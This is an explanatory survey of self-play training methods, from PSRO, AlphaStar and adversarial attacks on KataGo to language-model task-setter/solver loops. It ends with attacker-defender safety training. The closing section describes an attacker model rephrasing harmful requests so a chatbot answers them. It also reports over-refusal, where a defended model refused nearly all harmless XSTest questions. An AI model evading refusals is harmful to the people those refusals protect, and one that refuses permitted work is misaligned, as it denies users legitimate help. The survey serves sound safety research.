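Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against its own past in this way, starting with rock and switching whenever two replies are equally good. It plays rock once and paper twice, then cycles through three scissors, three rocks and three papers. After 21 choices it has played rock 7 times, paper 8 times and scissors 6 times. The best reply to that mixture earns 1/21 per round, and after 300 choices the best reply earns 1/300.

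The program's current strategy remains as easy to beat as before. Only the mixture of its past strategies improves, so the finished player has to pick one of them at random each round. In two-player zero-sum games the mixture always converges to a Nash equilibrium, but Hu and colleagues point out that convergence can take a very long time when there are many strategies.

### Policy-space response oracles

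Fictitious play gives every past strategy the same weight, however weak it was. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It keeps a growing population of policies, each of which is a complete way of playing the game, and repeats three steps:

1. Play the members of the population against one another and record the average results in a table.
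2. Use the table to decide how often each member should appear as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy against that mixture by reinforcement learning, and add it to the population.

Putting all the weight on the newest member gives the cycling procedure again, and equal weights give fictitious play. Another option is to treat the table as a small game and use its Nash equilibrium as the mixture.

If PSRO starts rock-paper-scissors with a population containing only rock, it first adds paper, the best response to rock. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between those two is to play paper every time, and PSRO adds scissors, the best response to that. With all three strategies in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response can gain anything against that mix, so PSRO stops. Training against only the latest opponent would also go from rock to paper to scissors,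 but it would then return to rock.

It had to add every strategy in the game to reach an equilibrium, which would be infeasible in poker or chess. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many larger games need relatively few strategies, but this isn't guaranteed.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tests PSRO on Leduc poker, whose six-card deck makes the game small enough to calculate exploitability (what best-responding opponents could gain) exactly. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of a neural-network version of fictitious play, but then levelled off, and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. PSRO picks one policy for a whole game, whereas the fictitious-play network learns an average for each decision, which matters late in a hand of poker. PSRO did better against a fixed set of opponents, presumably because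 it trains to exploit flaws.

The same paper shows how misleading results between training partners can be. Lanctot and colleagues ran a laser-tag experiment several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired players from different runs. On the smallest map, two players who had learned together scored 30.4 points between them, while players from different runs scored 20.0, a drop of 34%. On the largest map, the score fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a drop of 72%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these drops to 6% and 15%.

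### Sampling older opponents

Saving old versions during training and picking opponents from them at random takes less compute. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) tried this with simulated bodies that raced, wrestled and took penalty kicks. When two four-legged "ants" trained only against each other's latest version, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against random older versions was more stable.

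They then compared how far back to go. In a sumo contest, each wrestler trained against opponents from a different part of its own history, and the four resulting wrestlers fought one another. The rest of the bouts were draws:

| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent 20% of training | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
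| Most recent 50% | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training only against the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies, but the best range of versions to sample from differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. *CompetEvo* (2024), in which the fighters' bodies evolve along with their strategies, uses the same sampling method. According to the paper, the stronger side in a mismatch never develops a robust strategy because nothing tests it.

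Old versions of a policy can still share a weakness. Bansal and colleagues found that long training made policies good against particular opponents but not against opponents from other runs. Training three policies together, with each facing the others, produced a clearly better humanoid wrestler than training one alone, but made little difference for the ant.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, combined old opponents with new ones trained to find weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a "league" of 12 learning agents in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Each of the game's three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 started from a network trained to imitate human players. Training regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league, which grew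 to almost 900 players over 44 days.

| Type of agent | Opponents | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or past versions of them if the current ones are too strong | Whenever it adds a copy to the league |
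| League exploiter | All past players | With 25% probability when it adds a copy |

Only the main agents have to be good all-round players. DeepMind (2019), the company that built AlphaStar, compares the exploiters to a friend who practises with you to expose your flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. An exploiter's trick may be easy to counter, but the main agent still has to learn how. Restarting the exploiters encourages them to find different tricks.

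The league also chose past opponents by win rate. If $p$ is the learner's probability of beating an opponent, one weighting favours the hardest opponents:

$$w_{\text{hard}} = (1-p)^k$$

The exponent $k$ sets how strongly. The alternative is

$$w_{\text{even}} = p(1-p)$$

which is largest for an even match. For three opponents, the shares of training games would be:

| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal weights | Hardest first, $k=1$ | Hardest first, $k=2$ | $p(1-p)$ |
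|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |

Both weightings drop opponents that the learner always beats. The difference between them matters most when there is one dangerous opponent among many easy ones. Suppose the learner beats 99 opponents 90% of the time but one exploiter only 10% of the time. The exploiter gets 1% of the games with equal weights, and also with $p(1-p)$, because win rates of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same weight. With the hardest-first rule and $k=2$, it gets 45%.

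For this reason, AlphaStar by default picks the hardest opponents most often, but this can waste games on opponents that are far too strong to learn from. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore weighted opponents by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of winning, which favours evenly matched opponents. Some systems that set tasks for language models similarly favour problems of medium difficulty.

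Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setup with one race and one map. The first score below is the main agents' Elo rating, a chess-style rating, against a set of test opponents. The second measures the whole league against a rival league when both use their best mixture of players, and a higher score means that the league is less exploitable:

| League | Main agents' rating | League's score |
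|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The exploiters improved the main agents' rating and improved the league as a whole even more. A separate test without exploiters compared ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play had a rating of 1519, almost as good as the 1540 from mixing self-play with win-rate matchmaking. But the ratings didn't show how much plain self-play forgot. Its worst win rate against its own past versions was 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

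Around three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involved main agents alone. A cycle counted if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. The main agents were therefore mostly improving rather than cycling. In anonymous online games, the finished agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games didn't measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could play it repeatedly. AlphaStar later proved fragile against some uncommon strategies.

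Training a league also takes a lot of compute, and finding new weaknesses gets harder as the main agents improve. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal, which makes it much better at finding weaknesses. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) speeds up exploiters' training by rewarding them for reaching positions that the main agent rates as bad for itself. This was faster than ordinary training in noughts and crosses, Connect 4 and a boxing game, but it depends on the main agent rating its positions accurately.

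### Beating superhuman Go programs

The hardest test of self-play comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned mainly by playing itself, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) froze KataGo's network and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary could query the network to predict KataGo's moves but couldn't see its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

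One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After KataGo was given a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Its win rate fell as KataGo examined more positions per move, but not by enough to make search a practical defence:

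| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search (with the passing rule) | 100% |
| 4,096 (with the passing rule) | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 10 million positions, a move would take over an hour on good consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. Many researchers didn't expect this kind of rock-paper-scissors cycle at such a high level of play. An earlier theory held that games like Go become more transitive as players get better. One of the study's researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

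KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed only near the end, often one move before the capture. Bairamian and colleagues' shortcut would probably have done little to help an exploiter find this attack, because KataGo rated the losing positions as excellent.

Two copies of KataGo split their games evenly whether or not both misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones, so even scores between training opponents are almost no evidence of how exploitable they are. The win rate of an adversary newly trained to beat them is better evidence, although a low rate may only mean that the adversary needed more training.

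### What defensive training repaired

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks. Using a slightly different ring, it recovered to a 47% win rate against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

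Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the network design was to blame. The table gives results for attackers that the defender hadn't trained against:

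| Defence | Type of attack | Positions defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | Giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions added, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
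| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. Most of the other attacks exploited a different kind of weakness, using variations on the ring that human players find easy to defend against.

The defences did protect KataGo against any fixed attack, using little computation, and they made new attacks harder to train. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. That attacker had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender, so an attacker with few resources could still do well against a program with limited search.

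The nine-round experiment shows a weakness in measuring progress by playing saved checkpoints against one another. Defenders usually beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers usually beat all the earlier defenders, as expected when both sides improve without cycling. Yet a new opponent could still beat the final defender. Sidheekh and colleagues object to checkpoint tables because the worst opponent may never have appeared in training, and they were right in this case.

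Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, though they haven't shown this. They suggest that PSRO might discover strategies such as the ring attack during training and learn to defend against them. Another possibility is to find attacks with less computation, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders in the nine-round experiment.

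### Judging a whole population

Recent work on PSRO tries to choose new members that make the whole population less exploitable. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's members can achieve when the opponent can play any strategy in the full game.

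For example, if a population contains only rock and paper, its equilibrium is to play paper every time, which loses 1 per round to scissors. Playing rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time limits any opponent to an average gain of 1/3 per round, so the population exploitability is 1/3. The table of results between rock and paper doesn't show this because it leaves out scissors.

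Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that chooses the training mixture using only results between existing members of the population, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Their method trains several candidates against different mixtures, estimates the population exploitability with each one added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the strongest opponent found while making that estimate.

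In 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, the new method's population had an estimated exploitability of 0.046 after 154 million steps, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with the equilibrium mixture and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. These estimates rely on trained opponents, so they may be too low. In four smaller games, choosing among the same candidates at random gave much worse results, which suggests that the selection step matters. In Kuhn poker, one of these four games, the new method did no better than ordinary PSRO, probably because a small population already covers most of the game.

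Among other 2026 papers on PSRO, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* tries to reduce the number of games needed, *Simulation-Free PSRO* removes game simulation, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* uses language models to generate policies that people can read. Zhang and colleagues' test games are all tiny compared with Go, so their results don't show whether a population method could find and repair a weakness like KataGo's.

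## Training a task-setter against a solver

The rules of Go and StarCraft limit what an opponent can do, so it can only make the game harder by playing better. But a model that writes questions for another model to solve can ask anything, and the surest way to defeat the solver is to ask a question that has no answer.

Suppose the task-setter's reward is the solver's failure rate. A fair problem that the solver gets right one time in five earns 0.8, while an impossible one earns 1 and is much easier to write. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows this happening with mazes. A task-setter trained only to minimise the score of an agent that is learning to find its way walls off the goal. The agent then fails every time, and identical scores give it nothing to learn from. Training the task-setter better wouldn't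 help, because it has already found a best response to its reward, so the reward has to change.

### Rewards for hard but possible tasks

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second solver. The agent they want to train is the protagonist, and the other, the antagonist, is on the task-setter's side. The task-setter earns the difference between their scores on the maze $\theta$, known as regret:

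$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\text{antagonist}) - U_\theta(\text{protagonist})$$

If the antagonist reaches the goal 90% of the time and the protagonist 30%, the task-setter's reward is the difference, 0.6. If the goal is walled off, both agents score zero, so the task-setter gets no reward. It also gets none for an empty room, because both agents cross it easily. Once the protagonist has learned the simple mazes, the task-setter has to build harder ones to get any reward.

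Dennis and colleagues prove that if success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy solves every solvable maze, then minimising the worst-case regret yields such a policy. Maximising the worst-case score doesn't guarantee this. When one of the mazes is impossible, every policy has the same worst-case score, so a useless policy ranks as high as a good one.

True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, but PAIRED uses the antagonist as a stand-in for that policy. The task-setter therefore gets no reward for a solvable maze that defeats both agents, even if the protagonist could learn a lot from it. Estimates of exploitability have the same weakness when the trained responses are poor. Even so, PAIRED's agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained on random or worst-case mazes, and they did better in unfamiliar ones. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment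 Design with a Learned Adversary* is a later attempt to make the training steadier.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, apply the idea to language models without a second solver. One model both writes short Python problems and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python itself supplies the correct answers. If $p$ is the solver's measured success rate, the task-setter earns

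$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a model on mathematics questions, where no program checks the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the "correct" one. With $\hat p$ as the share of answers that match it, the task-setter earns

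$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

The two rewards favour quite different tasks:

| Measured rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Absolute Zero seems to pay most for tasks that are almost impossible, but the measured rate comes from a limited number of attempts. If the solver's true success rate is 1%, eight attempts will usually all fail, and the task-setter will get nothing. For $n$ attempts at a true success rate of $p$, its average reward works out as

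$$1 - p - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is 0.07 at a success rate of 1% and 0.47 at 10%. It peaks at 0.65 when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time.

PAIRED leads to the same formula. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues estimate regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. If the two agents are equally good, make $n$ attempts each, and score 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average regret is also $1 - p - (1-p)^n$. Adding a second solver can therefore have much the same effect as giving the task-setter no reward for unsolved tasks.

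A more important difference is that R-Zero's $\hat p$ measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. If nine of the ten answers are the same wrong number, $\hat p$ is 0.9 and R-Zero treats the question as easy. If all ten answers differ, $\hat p$ is 0.1, which might mean the question is hard or makes no sense.

R-Zero also penalises repetition. It groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward, so a question that would have earned 1.0 earns 0.75 if its group makes up a quarter of the batch. After its training turn, the task-setter writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree.

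### How much the solvers improved

Absolute Zero improved larger models more. The average score across coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for a 7-billion model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion model. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving.

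Training the task-setter contributed surprisingly little. For a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solving role and prompted the model for new tasks, the average still rose to 45.4, four-fifths of the full method's gain.

The project page for *R-Zero* gives average mathematics scores after each round, along with those of a solver trained on questions from an untrained task-setter:

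| Model | Before training | Untrained task-setter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. For the larger model, the untrained task-setter accounts for about half of the total improvement. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* never trains the task-setter and instead refines its tasks with a guided random search.

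A fourth round lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 46.52. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. One likely reason is that the solver was learning from worse answers. Using GPT-4o as the judge, Huang and colleagues found that the majority answer was right for 79% of the first round's questions, 69% of the second's and 63% of the third's. The questions were also getting harder, as intended. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but 47% of the third round's.

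Other systems level off at a similar point. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers improved from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds helped little or made it worse. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, also found little or no benefit from more rounds. But in *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images as well as text, the average score was still rising after five rounds.

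### Language Self-Play

Some tasks, such as giving advice, have no single correct answer to check or vote on. For these, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, score responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The same language model is trained as a solver to raise this score and as a task-setter to lower it. This is the zero-sum game that produced walled-off mazes, so the method needs a way to keep the prompts from becoming gibberish.

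The first safeguard is a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour. The original model would almost never write a random string of characters, so a task-setter that produces one receives a large penalty.

In some runs this wasn't enough, and the game still degenerated into nonsense. In one common failure, the solver answered most prompts in Python, whether or not that helped, because the reward model gave such answers high scores.

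Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model checks each exchange against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the response answers it, and awards a point for each. Both roles receive the score. If $V$ is the reward model's average score for the solver's answers to a prompt and $V_Q$ is their average quality score, the task-setter earns

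$$-V + V_Q$$

With some invented scores, the effect looks like this:

| Prompt | $V$ | $V_Q$ | Reward without quality score | Reward with quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear but hard | 2 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Clear and easy | 5 | 7 | −5 | 2 |

The quality score changes the task-setter's best choice from gibberish to a clear but hard prompt. The game is also no longer zero-sum, because both roles gain from a sensible exchange. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

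They used the method to train a 3-billion-parameter chat model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's. The original would win about a third of comparisons against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning on prompts from Alpaca, an existing dataset, raised the win rate to 40.9%. Self-play without such a dataset reached 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it, a difference too small to show that the score helped.

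A second experiment, which started from the model already trained on the Alpaca prompts, gives better evidence. Self-play with the quality score raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, while self-play without it lowered the rate to 40.0%. The gains came mostly from open-ended conversation, and results on one set of typical chatbot queries got worse. These experiments also used a more reliable reward model than the one that favoured Python, so the quality score may not be the only reason training was stable.

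### Filtering tasks before training

All these methods try to train the task-setter to write good tasks. A system can also exclude bad tasks from training. Absolute Zero does both. A task reaches the solver only if its program runs in Python without errors and gives the same output twice.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues separate the effects of the filter and the rewards. A 4-billion-parameter model plays both roles in a loop:

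1. The task-setter writes a Python program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program to find the true output.
3. The filter decides whether the task joins a pool of training tasks.
4. The solver draws tasks from the pool and predicts each output 16 times.
5. Both roles learn from their rewards.

The solver's reward comes in two types. A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. A self-agreement reward is the fraction of the 16 answers that are the same as the one being scored, so an answer that appears 12 times gets 0.75 whether or not it is right.

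The task-setter earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. Success means matching Python's output in the grounded version and matching the output the task-setter claimed in the ungrounded version. Under this formula, a task that the solver never gets right earns the full reward, so the filter has to keep out tasks with no definite answer.

With the filter on, a program must run and give the same output twice. With it off, any task in a readable format gets in. Pu and colleagues tested seven of the eight possible combinations, on Python and on a small synthetic language. The scores are shares of test problems solved, and the untrained model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the synthetic language:

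| Filter | Task-setter's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Synthetic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

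On Python, a solver that never saw a true answer did almost as well as one that did, as long as the run used the filter. Every run without the filter ended below 0.01.

Unfiltered runs with a grounded solver failed because the pool filled with programs that have no fixed output. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time, so even a perfect solver can't reliably predict its output. These programs explain why the solver stopped learning, but less clearly why it lost the ability it started with.

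The synthetic language rules out this problem. It has 15 operations and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. Here, without the filter, solvers trained with the grounded reward stayed near the starting score, while those rewarded for self-agreement fell well below it. The test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the filtered runs' gains over 0.53 are less certain than the fall to 0.18.

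### Agreement without correctness

Rewarding self-agreement can teach a solver the wrong answer even when some of its attempts are right. Suppose ten of the 16 answers are 7 and six are 9, and the true output is 9. Each 7 gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.63, and each 9 gets 6/16, or 0.38. The average is 0.53, so training makes 7 more likely and 9 less likely. A grounded reward would do the opposite. Once all 16 answers are 7, they all get the maximum reward, so there is no difference in reward to learn from.

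Pu and colleagues measure the damage by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its average self-agreement reward. Without the filter, this gap rose to almost 1 on Python within about 200 steps, which means the solver's answers nearly always agreed with each other but were almost never correct. With the filter, the gap stayed small. This is probably because a model solving a clear problem tends to reach the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, though the experiments don't test this directly.

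Engineers can't detect the collapse from the reward, because it rises as the solver gets worse. They have to check at least some answers against an outside source.

The collapse was faster when the task-setter's reward was grounded, a result Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to such a task-setter writing cleaner programs, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. In the synthetic language, the run with the grounded task-setter also ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18, so the paradox may be specific to the Python runs. The more secure finding is that giving the task-setter true answers doesn't protect a solver that learns only from its own agreement.

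### Letting some bad tasks through

A real filter will make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested how many are tolerable. They used the ungrounded task-setter and the self-agreement solver, and let through a fixed share of the tasks the filter should have rejected. They call this share the leak rate.

A leak rate of 5% raised the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. The solver's test accuracy hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%.

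A broader set of tests did not show the collapse at a leak rate of 40%. The average score over several kinds of coding task was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at a leak rate of 70%. The gap on the training tasks gave a much earlier warning than either test score.

Even with a perfect filter, the solver eventually stopped improving. With both rewards grounded, it learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and then stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the task-setter's proposals entered the pool. The strictest filter setting still gave the best results, even though looser settings would admit more tasks.

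Pu and colleagues also used a strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 without the leak. Oddly, the later leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start, which may mean that individual runs vary a good deal.

### Better filters or better rewards

*Survive or Collapse* argues that researchers have put too much effort into rewards and that the filter limits stability. The evidence is strong for Python tasks, but the study compares only two rewards for each role and doesn't test the more elaborate corrections it criticises, such as penalties for overconfidence. On the synthetic language, where tasks can't be ambiguous, the choice of reward determined which unfiltered runs collapsed.

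R-Zero's own tests suggest that both its filter and its repetition penalty matter. Removing the filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 1.7 points, while removing the penalty lowered it by 3.3. On general reasoning tests, removing the filter had the larger effect, lowering the score by 4.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the penalty.

R-Zero's filter is also much weaker than the one in *Survive or Collapse*. It checks whether the solver's answers partly agree, which is weak evidence that a question has an answer. A strict filter needs something like a Python interpreter, which most subjects don't have.

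A filter for validity also doesn't measure whether a task is worth solving. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how uncertain the solver is. A model learning to use image tools may be uncertain about a question that no tool would help it answer. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) proposes rewarding the task-setter when several solvers disagree with one another, instead of when one solver gives inconsistent answers. Changes like these can make valid tasks more useful, but where a reliable validity check exists, it makes sense to add that first.

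### Keeping tasks varied

Tasks can be valid and of the right difficulty but still lack variety. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran R-Zero for five rounds and found that its questions stopped becoming more varied between the first round and the second. Over the same period, the average agreement among the solver's answers to each question rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Most questions had become too easy to pass the filter, even though the reward is highest when agreement is 0.5.

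Measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so they did not show the change. The task-setter was reusing a few templates with different surface details. R-Zero's repetition penalty does little to prevent this because it also compares wording.

Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, prevents the task-setter from using a new random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary in each batch. Tokens (words or parts of words) needed for formatting are never blocked. If a template depends on ten particular tokens and the method blocks 25% of the vocabulary, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches, so the task-setter can't rely on a single template. The blocking applies both while the task-setter trains and while it writes the solver's questions.

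The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests after five rounds:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero without dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Blocking 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Blocking 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

For the larger model, five rounds without dropout produced almost no improvement, while blocking 25% of the vocabulary added 4.4 points. The smaller model gained only one point with milder dropout and lost points with stronger dropout, probably because it couldn't find good alternatives to so many blocked words. Simply making the task-setter's choices more random didn't work. At high randomness settings, the task-setter couldn't write enough valid questions to complete the first round.

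To check whether the questions themselves were better, Dineen and colleagues took the last round's questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs and kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. A new 4-billion-parameter model trained on questions from the runs with dropout scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for one trained on questions from the runs without it. Dropout also raised the share of questions in the right range of difficulty from 6.4% to 17.6%.

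Dropout lowered the average score by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter task-setter wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver. Dropout also doesn't fix wrong answers. With or without it, the share of questions for which the task-setter gave the correct answer fell from 56–81% in the first round to about 32–39% in the last.

Showing the task-setter examples is another way to increase variety. Absolute Zero shows it some of its own past tasks and asks for something different, and removing those examples lowered the average score from 46.8 to 43.8. Yu and colleagues compared prompts with and without human-written examples, using a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of task a set contains. Without examples, the most varied model they tested scored 12.0. Prompting with a whole dataset of examples gave 29.1, higher than the human-written set's 20.0. They measured only variety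 and did not train a solver on the tasks.

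## Training attackers and defenders for language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways to rephrase the requests so that the chatbot answers. Developers usually respond by collecting the attacks that worked, training the chatbot to resist them and waiting for new ones. In a newer approach, they train a second language model to attack the chatbot while the chatbot, called the defender, learns to resist. The main measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker makes the defender fail.

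The defender can win this game by refusing every request, just as a task-setter can beat any solver by asking an impossible question. The attack success rate is then zero, but the model is useless. Milder forms of this failure are called over-refusal. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested an existing defence, latent adversarial training, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The defence almost eliminated harmful answers to plain harmful requests. But the XSTest question set includes harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and the share of these that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

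Attacker-defender training therefore has to include harmless tasks and reward the defender for doing them.

### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites it without changing its intent, trying to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The same model then answers as the defender, under different instructions. Each role can reason before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

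A separate classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
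| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Half the requests in training are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always tells harmful requests from harmless ones averages 2. Both roles also get a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets some reward for preserving the request's intent, so the complete game is not exactly zero-sum.

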